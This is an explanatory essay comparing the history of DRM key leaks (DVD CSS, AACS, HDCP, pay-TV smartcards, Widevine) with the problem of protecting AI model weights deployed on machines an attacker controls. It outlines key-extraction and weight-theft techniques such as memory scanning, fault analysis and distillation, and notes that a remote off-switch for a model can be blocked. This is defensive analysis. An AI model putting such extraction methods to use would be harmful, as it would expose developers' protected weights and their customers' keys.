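# Lessons from DRM and white-box cryptography for protecting AI model weights on machines an attacker controls

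## What is the problem of keeping a secret on a machine the attacker controls?

Digital rights management (DRM) means technical measures that let a customer's device play or run material while trying to stop the customer from copying it. For some thirty years, film studios, broadcasters and software firms have used DRM to sell satellite channels, discs, streamed series and games in encrypted form. The customer's own player, set-top box or phone decrypts the material, so the equipment that has to protect the secret belongs to the person who may want to take it.

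Companies that build artificial intelligence are now in the same position. A neural network consists of an architecture, the layout of its calculations, and weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has both can run the network without the developer's help or permission. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the answers can guard them like any other valuable file. But developers also put models on phones, cars, cameras and PCs, and the largest developers have begun to place them in other companies' buildings. For example, Amazon's cloud customers can now run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

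In both trades, the secret ends up on an attacker-controlled machine, meaning a computer whose owner or operator can inspect and alter its software, and often its hardware. That owner or operator is also the party the seller wants to keep the secret from.

### Why encryption does not settle the matter

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short string of digits, can read it. In the textbook case, two people who trust each other communicate over a line that an eavesdropper can tap. With modern ciphers, an eavesdropper who copies the encrypted file gains nothing. But when a studio sends someone an encrypted film, the recipient and the eavesdropper are the same person. The film will not play unless the studio gives that person's machine the key or some means of getting it.

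The attacker does not need to break the cipher. As Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) pointed out, the key is in the machine's memory when it is used, and a simple debugger (a programmer's tool for pausing a running program and looking inside it) will show it. Malicious software can also find keys by searching memory, because a good key looks more random than most of the data around it.

*A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, a companion paper by Chow, Eisen and colleagues, describes what such an attacker can do. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, can choose its inputs and can see the outputs. In what the paper calls the white-box attack context, the attacker also has the program itself and can follow it instruction by instruction, examine intermediate results and change them while it runs to see what happens.

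Designers have two main ways to protect the key. White-box cryptography is software that encrypts or decrypts and is designed to hide its key from someone who can read and run the code. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Either may make the key much harder to reach, but the key is still on the machine.

### A film, from the service to the screen

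*MPEG-CENC* (Buchanan, 2024), an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, describes how a typical streamed film reaches the screen. The service encrypts the film under a content key specific to that film and can offer the same encrypted file to every subscriber. The file includes a label for the key it needs, but not the key itself. When a subscriber presses play, a decryption module on the device asks the service for a licence. The module proves that it is genuine with a device key, a longer-lived secret that the manufacturer built into the chip or hid in the software. The service checks the module and the subscription, then sends the licence. In the basic scheme described in the 2020 textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM*, the licence contains the content key, encrypted with a key unique to the user, and the terms on which the user may use the film. The module recovers the content key, decrypts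 the still-compressed video and passes it to a decoder, which turns it into pictures and sends them to the screen over a link that has its own encryption.

Stealing the encrypted file gets a thief nowhere, but almost everything after it leaks. Buchanan ranks the leaks roughly from easiest to hardest:

- **The screen.** Pointing a camera at it always works and gives a poor copy.
- **The video link.** Cheap splitters defeat its encryption. The copy is much better, though the thief has to compress the video again and loses some quality or ends up with a bigger file.
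- **The decrypted stream.** Data caught between the decryption module and the decoder gives a perfect copy.
- **The content key.** This also gives a perfect copy, and the key is short enough to send in a text message.
- **The device key.** With it an attacker can discard the module, put their own program in its place and ask the service for content keys directly.

The device key is perhaps the hardest of these to get, and it is the most useful. An attacker who steals it still needs a paid account, but can use the key to unlock every film available to that account. The 1999 break of DVD protection began with a key of this kind, taken from a software player.

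### The same journey for a model file

Model weights can be delivered in much the same way. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a reference design in which the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the file in ordinary storage, while a key server controls the content key. A loader starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host machine. The hardware then signs a statement identifying the software running there, a process called remote attestation, and the statement includes a public key generated for this exchange. The server checks the statement, uses the public key to encrypt the content key so that only this TEE can decrypt it, and sends it to the loader. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE, and the model can start answering.

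The key server corresponds to the film's licence server, and the signing key in the chip corresponds to the device key. Many models have no such protection. *Amulet* (2025), a proposal for shielding models on edge devices (users' phones, cars, cameras and PCs that run models locally), notes that these models are often stored on the device in plaintext.

A decrypted film is the product itself, and it passes through memory a little at a time because it must eventually reach a viewer. Nobody needs to see a model's weights, and no ordinary use requires them to leave the machine, but the processor multiplies its inputs by them, layer after layer, for every word of every answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this calculation needs full access to the weights, which number from hundreds of billions to a few trillion in the largest models. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating on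 data without decrypting it, would remove the need to decrypt the weights, but in mid-2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require.

The whole secret therefore has to be in memory, in usable form, for as long as the model is in service. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in a graphics processor's memory in response to this exposure, warns that someone with physical access to the processor can still recover plaintext weights from its memory, even on chips with TEE features.

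An attacker can look for the weights in more places than memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for devices with Arm processors, adds the flash storage that holds the file, peripheral devices that an attacker can misuse to read memory directly, and the software that runs the model, which an attacker may trick into handing over the weights. Some leaks happen outside the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account and edits one policy on the key server to gain permission to decrypt the weights. A careless backup of the unencrypted weights would also expose them.

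The rough counterpart of pointing a camera at the screen is to query the model, collect its answers and use them to train a substitute. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) includes this among the device owner's capabilities, and assumes that the owner gathers a small amount of labelled data this way, typically less than 1% of the original training set. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the substitute is trained on the model's output.

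### What the attacker may be after

An attacker who controls the machine may want the key, the plaintext, or just the use of the protected program. A defence can block one of these goals without blocking the others.

Key extraction, which means recovering the secret key itself, is most useful to an attacker when one key unlocks many things, as a device key does. The content key of a model file unlocks only one model, so the attacker's main goal is the plaintext weights, and the key is a way to get them. Someone who has the plaintext weights and the architecture can run the model anywhere, retrain it or give it away without dealing with the developer again.

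Code lifting means copying the whole protected program and using it unchanged, without learning the key. In *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*, Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020) give an example from DRM, where a user who cannot find the key inside a decryption program can still give other people the entire program, which contains the key. *White-box Cryptography with Device Binding* adds that the copier does not even have to understand the code. The equivalent for a model would be to copy an app together with its encrypted model file and run both on other machines for free.

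Chow and colleagues anticipated this but still thought hiding the key was worthwhile, because it forces the attacker to use the installed copy. Alpirez Bock and colleagues argue instead that a program which protects only against key extraction gives no meaningful security in most uses. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the installed copy can run on other machines. Hiding the key achieves rather little if the copy runs on any computer. Device binding, or hardware binding, makes decryption depend on something in one device's hardware, so the copy runs only there and the attacker gets no more use from it than that device can provide.

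Whoever controls a machine can still operate a program that is bound to it. Buchanan's attack obtains decrypted video without learning any key, by controlling the player's inputs and recording its outputs. Model weights are less exposed to this kind of attack than films are, because a properly working model outputs answers rather than its weights.

### What the defender can settle for

The most ambitious goal is prevention, which means ensuring that nobody ever extracts the secret. Buchanan considers this hopeless for keys on a device the attacker owns, because the keys are somewhere on the device and a sufficiently determined person will find them. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a theorem. Chow and colleagues, writing from the defender's side, said that nobody knew how strong white-box software could be made, and they had no security proofs for their own.

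They did promise extra work for the attacker, which amounts to delay. A defender who settles for delay expects the secret to come out and tries to make that happen late, or at great expense to the attacker. Whether this is good enough depends on how fast the secret loses its value. Size can also help by making a stolen program harder to distribute. Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe "incompressible" programs, which are very large and stop working if anyone trims them. Large models are already big, though they tolerate a good deal of compression.

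Revocation means making new content unusable by a device whose keys have leaked. Pay-television broadcasters designed their whole system around it. The set-top box passes encrypted messages from the broadcast to a smartcard, and the card returns the keys that unscramble the picture. *Copyright and DRM* gives an example of another kind of message: "smartcard number 123356, your subscriber hasn't paid, stop working until further notice". Broadcasters put the keys in the card because they could replace a card cheaply after a break, whereas replacing every box would have been too expensive. Revocation works for them because they have something new to send every evening, but it does nothing about a film that somebody has already copied. Similarly, a developer can refuse a compromised device the next model but can't stop a leaked model from running.

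The remaining option is to trace a leak to its source. A seller can watermark each customer's decryption program so that a copy found online can be traced to one customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server for a similar reason. For especially risky models, they also recommend keeping the server disconnected except when the weights need decrypting. Tracing prevents leaks only through fear of being caught, so it works only against people who can be identified and have something to lose.

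### Anonymous devices and named partners

On edge devices there is usually no such culprit. A popular app can give millions of people the same model, and it takes only one skilled owner to extract it and spread copies. *LoREnc* (2026), a method for encrypting selected parts of a model, assumes that anyone holding the device can inspect its memory and analyse the weight files. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent. *Copyright and DRM* recalls that hobbyists broke the copy protection on mass-market software for the intellectual challenge and published the results anonymously, and that suing individuals over a few dollars cost more than it brought in.

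Research on protecting edge models tends to assume a less capable owner than this. *TZ-LLM* leaves out physical attacks on memory because the Arm feature it relies on does not encrypt memory. *LoREnc* leaves out leaked keys and physical side channels (clues such as a chip's power use). These exclusions are reasonable ways to make a research problem manageable, but the owner of a phone can open it, so the designs protect only against an owner who sticks to software.

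A partner is an identified organisation, such as a cloud company or a corporate customer, that runs a developer's weights on machines it operates. Amazon's new offer is a formal example. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that it covers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The customer supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and Amazon manages the equipment through its own cloud. Installation normally takes three to six months once the site is ready. Google has a similar arrangement, and Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* describes Gemini 3 Flash running on customers' premises with attestation. Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres* reports that Dell is also working to bring the Grok models to customers' sites.

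The customer mostly wants to keep sensitive records in-house, and the chip maker NVIDIA cites more predictable costs as another motive. The developer wants only approved software to access the weights. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* calls both requirements reasonable, but they are difficult to meet on the same machine.

To protect model weights, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the roles of operator, customer and developer. The operator keeps the machines running but never receives unencrypted weights or model keys. The customer decides which data goes in and doesn't receive the weights either. The developer gets no access to the customer's infrastructure or stored data. This should keep an administrator from reading the weights with ordinary administrative tools. It does not cover side channels or physical attacks, and the operator has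 physical access to the machine. Against those attacks, the developer has to rely on contracts, inspections and the operator's wish to stay in business.

Such pressures have worked before. *Copyright and DRM* describes how sellers of expensive business software turned to licence servers, which control how many copies a company may run at once. An engineer could still defeat this control by taking the program apart, but large firms lost interest after a few were sued. However, the thief in a partner's data centre may not be the partner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, whether as an insider or by breaking in from elsewhere, and such an attacker has signed no contract with the developer.

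## How were the keys protecting DVDs, Blu-ray discs and pay television exposed?

Film studios sell to the public, so they had no contract with the people who would own the players. When electronics companies introduced the DVD in 1996, Hollywood refused to release its best films on it without copy protection. According to *Copyright and DRM*, engineers designed the Content Scramble System (CSS) in a rush and added it at the last minute. CSS protected DVDs for about three years before it was broken.

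### DVD: a leaked key and a weak cipher

CSS has three layers of keys. A title key encrypts each film file on the disc, and a disk key encrypts the title keys. A player key, the CSS version of a device key, decrypts the disk key. The computer scientist David Touretzky explained this to a California court in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (2001). There were 409 player keys, and each disc carried a copy of its disk key encrypted under each one. A player tried its keys until one worked.

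This layout let the studios revoke a leaked player key for future discs. Different products had different keys, so the studios could stop using the leaked one on new discs, and players with other keys would still work.

The CSS keys that protected DVDs were 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, too few to be secure even in 1999. Frank Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, explains that the designers kept the keys short to comply with US export rules, which were meant to keep exported ciphers breakable. He had heard by email that people were already finding the keys by trying every possibility.

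The DVD consortium required makers of software players to disguise their code, which contained the player key. In 1999 reverse engineers extracted the key from Xing's software player. The Berkman Klein Center's *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* follows the news through a mailing list for people who wanted to play DVDs on Linux. On 22 September someone announced a copying program called Speed Ripper. On 1 October a developer, Derek Fawcus, reported receiving source code for what was supposedly the secret CSS algorithm. The next day he confirmed that it worked and used the same key as Speed Ripper. On 6 October a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, announced DeCSS, a Windows program that decrypted a disc and saved the film.

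Besides piracy, one motive for breaking DVD encryption was to play discs on Linux. Linux had no licensed player because its users share their source code and the consortium wanted player code kept obscure. Pirates could also copy DVDs without DeCSS. Touretzky points out that the first copying programs let a licensed player decrypt the disc and captured the pictures from the computer's video card.

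As the design intended, the studios stopped using the Xing key, and players that relied on it could not play new films. If the cipher had been secure, this would have limited the damage to discs already on sale.

Fawcus and others began posting decryption source code to the list on 22 October, and five days later Stevenson announced that the algorithm was flawed. CSS scrambles data by combining the output of two small pseudorandom number generators. Two bytes of the key set the first generator's starting position, and the other three set the second's. An attacker who knows six bytes of the combined output can guess the first generator's starting position, subtract its contribution and work out what the second must have produced. If the result doesn't fit the rest of the known output, the guess was wrong. The attacker has to try at most 65,536 starting positions, instead of about a trillion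 keys.

*More on CSS* (1999), an email Stevenson sent on 30 October, describes how he then attacked the player keys. Each disc stores its disk key encrypted separately under all 409 player keys. Anyone with the Xing key could decrypt the disk key, which gave them both the encrypted and unencrypted versions of it for every other player key. CSS added an extra mixing step to protect keys, but an attacker could undo it with 256 guesses. People could now work out other companies' player keys by comparing a few discs, and a "deluge" of them soon appeared on the list.

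Stevenson's last attack needed no player key. Each disc carries a check value that lets a player confirm it has decrypted the disk key correctly. The attack worked backwards from this value to the disk key in about 2^25 (34 million) steps, which took an ordinary 450 MHz PC under 18 seconds.

The studios could remedy Xing's failure to hide a key by retiring that key. The weakness of the cipher was a separate problem with no remedy, because replacing the cipher would have made every existing DVD player useless. Stevenson concluded that CSS would have failed even if all the player keys had been safe in hardware. That is right once the algorithm is public, but the algorithm was also secret until someone reverse engineered it, presumably from software. If DVDs had played only on hardware players, CSS might have lasted somewhat longer, but a single disclosure of the algorithm would still have been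 enough to break it.

Legal action did not make the DVD code secret again. In December 1999 the DVD licensing body sought an order against 72 defendants, most of whom it could identify only by web address. It won an injunction in January 2000, but by then people around the world had copied the code. When Touretzky searched for one of the decryption packages in September 2001, half of the first 18 sites he checked had a copy. The spread of the code did less commercial harm than the studios had feared. A DVD still took hours to send over a home connection in 2001, and *Copyright and DRM* notes that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales.

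### Blu-ray and HD DVD: revocation that came too late

HD DVD and Blu-ray, the rival formats that followed, shared a much better design called the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). It uses AES, a published cipher, with 128-bit keys. The attackers in the events below all went after keys instead of breaking the cipher.

The licensing body, AACS LA, gives each player a set of device keys. Under its specification (AACS LA, 2019), every disc carries a Media Key Block, which is essentially a table of encrypted copies of one secret, the media key. The player uses its device keys to calculate a processing key, which decrypts one entry in the table to give the media key. The player then uses the media key to obtain the title keys, which decrypt the film.

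To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new Media Key Block for future discs. The keys form a tree with a player at each leaf, and each player can calculate every key except those on the path from its own leaf to the root. AACS LA therefore encrypts the media key under the key at the revoked player's leaf, which every other player can calculate. Revoking scattered players takes an average of 1.28 table entries per player. The numbering has room for about two billion players, so in principle each could have its own keys.

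Each hardware player had its own keys. Michael Ayers of AACS LA told reporters that the organization could revoke one hardware player without affecting any other, according to CDRinfo. Copies of a software player shared keys, so a leak from one copy affected everyone who had bought the program.

Attackers started with single films and worked up towards the player. Cracks for individual discs began to appear in December 2006. The following month, a post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, explained where the keys came from. WinDVD, a popular software player, left a film's key in the computer's memory after playing it. Websites were soon offering keys for about fifty HD DVD discs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon. (Readers corrected one detail: these keys were a step above title keys, and each unlocked all the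 title keys on its disc.)

At this stage AACS LA had a reason to do nothing, because blacklisting WinDVD would annoy its honest users and might provoke the attackers into publishing more. The Princeton researchers expected an uneasy balance, in which clever attackers would limit what they released to avoid losing their source of keys.

In February 2007 someone called Arnezami published a processing key that could decrypt every AACS disc then on sale. Each player can calculate billions of processing keys, so AACS LA could have limited what one key could decrypt by using different ones on different discs. But Princeton CITP's *AACS* series pointed out that all existing discs seemed to list the same 512. Varying them would have forced Arnezami to extract and publish many keys, and each would have revealed more about which player he was using. The single key he published narrowed the search only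 to one in every 512 players. No disc the researchers had seen used a separate feature for tracing leaks, although AACS LA had required every player to support it. The researchers called this a mystery, and one reader suggested that the disc makers' production process wasn't ready.

By 24 February, readers of Slashdot (2007) were discussing a device key from WinDVD. Engadget's *AACS cracked again* reports that a user called ATARI Vampire built on Arnezami's approach and found the key by studying memory while the program ran. An attacker with a device key can calculate processing keys for other discs, so changing the 512 would no longer be enough, and AACS LA had to revoke the player.

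On 6 April Corel, the owner of WinDVD, released an update and blamed hackers who had obtained its licensing keys. A forum post by matome (2007), *Mandatory WinDVD software patch*, reproduces Corel's notice. Later that month AACS LA announced that it had expired the compromised keys and that customers could get new ones through an online update. The EFF, a digital rights group, quoted a journalist who called the process "a blunt instrument" because it affected every user of the software, whether or not they had copied a film.

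The first discs to block the leaked keys were due in shops on a Tuesday in late May. A few customers got them early and confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. Before the release date, SlySoft, an Antiguan company, updated its copying program, AnyDVD, to handle the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* concluded that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player some time before and kept it secret until the leaked keys stopped working. After three months of work by AACS LA, the software companies and the disc factories, AnyDVD's customers could still copy the new discs on the official release date.

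### Ninety days' notice and a stock of stolen keys

Much of the three months was required by contract. AACS LA had to give manufacturers ninety days' notice before blacklisting their keys, so that the manufacturers could update customers' players first. Without the update, those players couldn't have played new films.

AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) still has a period of this length for keys that several players share. After deciding to expire such a key, AACS LA waits sixty days before releasing the new Media Key Block, and disc makers then wait another thirty before selling anything that contains it. During those ninety days the manufacturer must try in good faith to replace the key in most of its players. AACS LA may allow up to ninety days more if the manufacturer is working on a viable repair.

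A manufacturer can delay revocation further by objecting. It usually has fifteen days to respond to a revocation request, and any dispute goes to an arbitrator, who aims to finish within a month. This protects companies from losing a product over a mistaken accusation, but the stolen key can still be used to decrypt discs during the process.

Attackers have no notice period, so someone with keys from several players can use one until AACS LA revokes it, then switch to the next. With a ninety-day cycle, four hidden keys last about a year. Shortening the notice period would have helped only up to a point, because pressing and shipping discs takes several weeks anyway. How much each week matters depends on how fast a film loses its value, which Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) series included in a formula.

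The 2022 agreement limits how useful it is to hoard stolen keys. A shared device key expires in the first scheduled update seventeen months after AACS LA delivers it, even if no one has reported a leak. A thief who saves such a key for two years can still open old discs with it, but not new ones.

Even so, SlySoft was breaking Media Key Blocks faster than AACS LA could update them in 2007, according to slides from a talk at a Chaos Computer Club event that December. CDRinfo reported that instructions for getting round the WinDVD update were already on a hackers' forum, and that another workaround combined the update with the HD DVD drive from an Xbox 360. One Slashdot reader had predicted in February that hackers would soon find any new key in memory, as they had found the old one.

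The slides also describe a more promising idea. AACS allows hardware players to use additional data on the disc that ordinary PC drives do not read. Keys from a hardware player are then of little use in a copying program on a PC, so attackers have less to gain from breaking the hardware, though it is no harder to break.

### HDCP: one secret behind every device

Revocation works only if the licensing body can tell a stolen key from a legitimate one. That is no longer possible with High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed to encrypt video on the cable between a disc player or set-top box and a television, and to let each device check that the other has a licence.

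Every HDCP device contains a public key, which it shares with other devices, and a matching private key. When two devices connect, each combines its private key with the other's public key. Both get the same number, which they use to encrypt the video. The results match only because the licensing body calculates all the private keys from one master key, using a procedure with special mathematical properties.

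In September 2010 somebody posted the master key for HDCP, Intel's copy protection protocol, online. News of it broke on 14 September and Intel confirmed two days later that the key was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Intel was still trying to find out how it had leaked. The leak may not have required an insider, because Scott Crosby and colleagues had shown in 2001 that anyone who collected the keys of a modest number of devices could reconstruct the master key.

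Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains why the leak ended both of HDCP's protections. An eavesdropper who watches two devices connect can calculate their private keys and decrypt the video, and an unlicensed manufacturer can generate keys that every television accepts. Blacklisting keys doesn't help because anyone with the master key can make more. With AACS, a leak from one player had left the other players' keys intact.

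The leak of the HDCP master key had modest consequences. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, relayed the view that exploiting it required custom hardware, whereas anyone could download DeCSS. Intel expected several hundred licensees to keep using HDCP and said it could sue makers of circumvention devices under US copyright law, as TechSpot reported. According to the Princeton post, little would change for consumers, and HDCP was more a means of shaping the electronics market than a security system. The hardware designer behind Bunnie Studios used the key to build an open-source device that replaces parts of an encrypted picture without decrypting the original video. He argued that this use was legal and weakened the case for treating the master key purely as a piracy tool.

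For model weights, the closest parallel is the signing keys that chips use for remote attestation. A chip maker that calculated every chip's key from a single stored secret would take the same risk as Intel. Someone who obtained the secret could impersonate any chip the company had ever made, and the developer's key server could not detect the impersonation.

### Pay television: a war the operators could keep fighting

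Satellite and cable operators had lost many secrets by the time the DVD came out. Their great advantage over the disc makers was that they communicated with their equipment constantly.

In pay-television systems of the early 1990s, the subscriber's smartcard calculated a new key about twice a second from messages in the broadcast and a master key stored on the card. A pirate who extracted the master key could make cards that calculated the same keys.

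Hobbyists found several ways to get around pay-television scrambling without opening a card. Everyone watching a programme used the same stream of keys, so a subscriber could record the keys and post them online for others who had taped the scrambled broadcast. This needed a special adapter, and few viewers bothered. More damagingly, somebody bought a second-hand PC and recovered an operator's entire subscriber management system, including the master keys, from its hard disk. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a genuine card and ignored any command to switch off.

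Pay-television operators could broadcast only about ten messages a second, so telling each of five million subscribers that they were still allowed to watch would have taken days. Instead, operators mostly sent messages to switch off the cards of people who had stopped paying. Hobbyists responded with "blockers", which kept those messages from reaching the card, so a customer could cancel the subscription and keep watching. A remote off-switch for an AI model would have the same flaw on a machine whose owner controls the network connection. Requiring the model to get regular permission to continue would be safer.

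The scrambling was also weak. Ross Anderson, who wrote *Copyright and DRM*, had found in 1985 that one of the ciphers could be broken in much the same way that Stevenson later broke CSS, by guessing the contents of one generator and working out the other. Some scrambled pictures could even be reassembled without a key, because neighbouring lines of a television picture look alike. Markus Kuhn did this in 1995, but he needed a university supercomputer to keep up with the broadcast. By 2000 a PC was fast enough, but the major operators were already switching to digital encryption.

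Commercial pirates preferred to attack the cards. They examined the chips with fine probes and were selling clones within months of each new issue. Operators were unwilling to replace the cards more than once a year, because new ones cost several dollars per subscriber and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month. Pirates could therefore expect to sell clones for much of each card's life. By mid-1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Most of them came by mail order from Dublin, because a court case against a pirate in Ireland had failed and the European law that eventually closed this legal gap took years.

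Pay television operators got better at fighting piracy in the periods between issuing new cards. One of their best methods was to send a message that the card ran as a small program. Engineers bought pirate cards and looked for any calculation that gave a different result on genuine cards, even if the difference was an accident of timing. They then broadcast that calculation as part of the program for computing the next key. Pirate cards computed the wrong key until their makers found the problem.

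A system called Eurocrypt also had revocation built in from the start, with a tree of keys somewhat like the one in AACS. An operator with ten million customers could shut out a leaked card and give everyone else a new master key in fewer than fifty messages, which took about five seconds at ten messages a second. AACS LA needed three months to do the equivalent on disc. The operator still had to find out which key the pirates were using, and some pirate cards contained several keys.

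Switching off a pirate's cards quickly was not always the best policy, however. Anderson suggests letting the pirate build up a sizeable business first. By then the pirate will have driven out competitors, and switching off the cards will teach many angry customers not to buy another. But waiting too long gives the pirate enough money to become a lasting problem. Operators also learned to put hidden features in their cards and activate them only after a break. SlySoft, on the attacking side, likewise held stolen keys in reserve until it needed them.

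Better chips and relentless legal action finally contained the piracy. Manufacturers built secret encryption algorithms into the card's circuitry. A pirate could no longer read out a program with a probe and had to trace thousands of logic gates, which only a handful of laboratories could do. The industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants or otherwise sponsored them, and monitored the rest.

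Sky also went after the sellers, who were easier to find than the programmers who wrote DeCSS because they had to advertise, take payments and mail cards to customers. Chris Cary, a British pirate, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card and sold copies through a front company in Ireland, where selling them was still legal. Sky's security consultants planted a spy in his Dublin sales office, and she photocopied enough documents to prove that he was running the business from Britain. The British authorities didn't want to prosecute, so Sky brought a private prosecution and won. When Cary absconded from an open prison, Sky's detectives tracked him to New Zealand, where he had travelled on a dead man's passport.

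Anderson doesn't try to separate the effect of the chips from that of the lawsuits, and they probably depended on each other, because a few laboratories are easier to watch than thousands of hobbyists. Cloning never stopped completely, and operators later sued each other over who was behind it. Set-top boxes are now so cheap that the card is often soldered in place, and the operator replaces the whole box if its security is broken.

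## How have Widevine and PlayReady, which protect streamed video, held up?

Satellite broadcasts went one way, so an operator could send a smartcard a command to switch off but could not check that it had arrived. A streaming service is in a stronger position because the customer's device must request a key from it before a film will play, and the service can refuse.

Most large streaming services use Google's Widevine or Microsoft's PlayReady, according to *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard* (Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues, 2024). Both put the content key in a licence that only the requesting module can use. Some licences need renewing during playback, which gives the service another chance to refuse.

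The service can therefore refuse a device, send it lower-quality video or stop accepting its keys, without waiting for a factory to press new discs. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, content owners can also refuse devices that have not been updated recently.

### Widevine's levels and keys

Widevine, which Google bought in 2010, is on more than five billion devices, according to *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022). It has three security levels. At L1, the most secure, a TEE both decrypts and processes the video. At L2, the TEE decrypts the video but passes it to ordinary software for processing. At L3, Widevine runs as an ordinary program and hides its keys only with obfuscation and white-box cryptography. Android phones use either L1 or L3.

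On a phone, the chain of keys starts with the keybox, a 128-byte record containing an identifier and a 128-bit device key. The device key mainly protects the delivery of a second secret, an RSA private key, which Google's server normally sends once and can replace later. The module uses the RSA key to sign licence requests and to decrypt a temporary session key in each reply. It calculates another key from the session key and uses it to decrypt the content key, which decrypts the film. An attacker who has the device key can follow the same steps to get the content key.

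Widevine supports high-definition video only at L1, so someone who breaks L3 should get a copy below high definition. The restriction also lowers video quality for honest customers whose devices support only L3. According to Android Police, the OnePlus 5T and earlier OnePlus phones could not play Netflix in 1080p for this reason.

### How people broke the software version

On 2 January 2019 David Buchanan, who later wrote the *Phrack* article on streaming, said on Twitter that he had broken L3 after "a few evenings of work". The module used white-box AES to hide a key. He recovered it with differential fault analysis, which means disturbing a calculation and comparing the wrong results with the right one. Ordinary video software could then decrypt the streams. Android Police reported that he considered this a design flaw that Google could not fix. More obfuscation would make the attack harder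 but slow the software down.

He targeted Chrome on Linux, and the tweet is the only public account of what he did. In October 2020 Tomer Hadad published working code for the next break, a Chrome extension for Windows containing an RSA private key that every Windows copy of L3 shared. He had extracted the key from a white-box program by what he called "some mathematical tricks". According to *WideLeak*, by Patat, Sabt and Fouque, Google responded in November with a copyright notice to remove the extension and its copies from GitHub, the code-sharing site. Such notices have not stopped people from writing new tools. TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* describes the later removal of one after a complaint from the subscription site OnlyFans.

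Qi Zhao also extracted a key from L1 in 2021. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems*, by Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, reports that Zhao recovered the keybox of a Pixel 4 phone from Qualcomm's TEE. Zhao did not show how to use the keybox to decrypt a film.

*Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* supplied the missing steps for extracting a device key from L3, the weaker version of Widevine. The researchers first studied the stronger version, L1, because its program was not obfuscated and still contained plain debugging messages. They then used what they had learned about the protocol to attack L3. The L3 code was hard to read, but it still had to put the device key in memory to use it. The researchers watched the memory involved in cryptographic operations and recognised the keybox by its layout. This gave them the device key of a Nexus 5 phone without undoing the obfuscation,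 much as attackers had found WinDVD's keys in 2007. They reported the flaw to Google, which issued a patch, and handed over the extracted keys so that the companies could revoke them.

A patch doesn't protect phones that no longer receive updates. In *WideLeak*, Patat and colleagues tested ten streaming apps on a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that was running version 3.1.0 of Widevine's module when the current version was 15.0. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz would not play films on it, but the other seven apps, including Netflix and Hulu, did. The researchers obtained unprotected films from all of those seven except Amazon Prime Video, which used its own embedded copy of Widevine on L3 phones.

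The best picture they got was 960 by 540 pixels. All the services they could check used a different key for each resolution, so the keys sent to an L3 phone could not decrypt the high-definition files. But every subscriber received the same key for a given film at a given resolution, so one person's extracted key would decrypt everyone else's copy at that resolution.

Google had advised streaming services not to serve outdated devices and to encrypt audio with a separate key. Only Amazon clearly followed the advice on audio. Netflix, myCanal and Salto sent it unencrypted, so anyone with the link could play it without an account. Netflix did not know this until Patat and colleagues contacted it. Serving old phones looks more deliberate, because a service that refuses them loses paying customers. The researchers concluded that many services cared more about reaching those customers than about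 applying Widevine's revocation rules.

In October 2025 Felipe Custodio Romero, a researcher at the security firm Neodyme, presented another attack on L3 at the hack.lu conference. The usual tools required full control of a phone, and he wanted a method that did not. Neodyme's *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3* explains that he ran Google's library in an emulator, a program that imitates the phone, and spent most of the project getting it to work there. He began with almost no knowledge of L3's internals and had never used fault analysis, but the encryption steps were "surprisingly easy to find". He needed fewer than ten faults to reveal the first bytes of the key that protected the keybox.

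In *Revisiting Widevine L3*, Custodio Romero (2025) could use the keybox to request new device certificates. He also showed how undoing the obfuscation made it possible to generate custom keyboxes. However, the library he studied dated from April 2018. He had chosen Android 9 because a tutorial recommended it, and only later noticed how old its copy of Widevine was. His result is good evidence that an old version becomes easy to break, but much weaker evidence about the version Google ships now.

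### PlayReady: a longer job with a better picture

PlayReady has a software level, SL2000, and a hardware level, SL3000. The software version on Windows went longer without a publicly known break than Widevine L3 did. Microsoft builds parts of it with Warbird, a tool that encrypts and obfuscates programs, and runs those parts inside the Protected Media Path, a guarded section of Windows.

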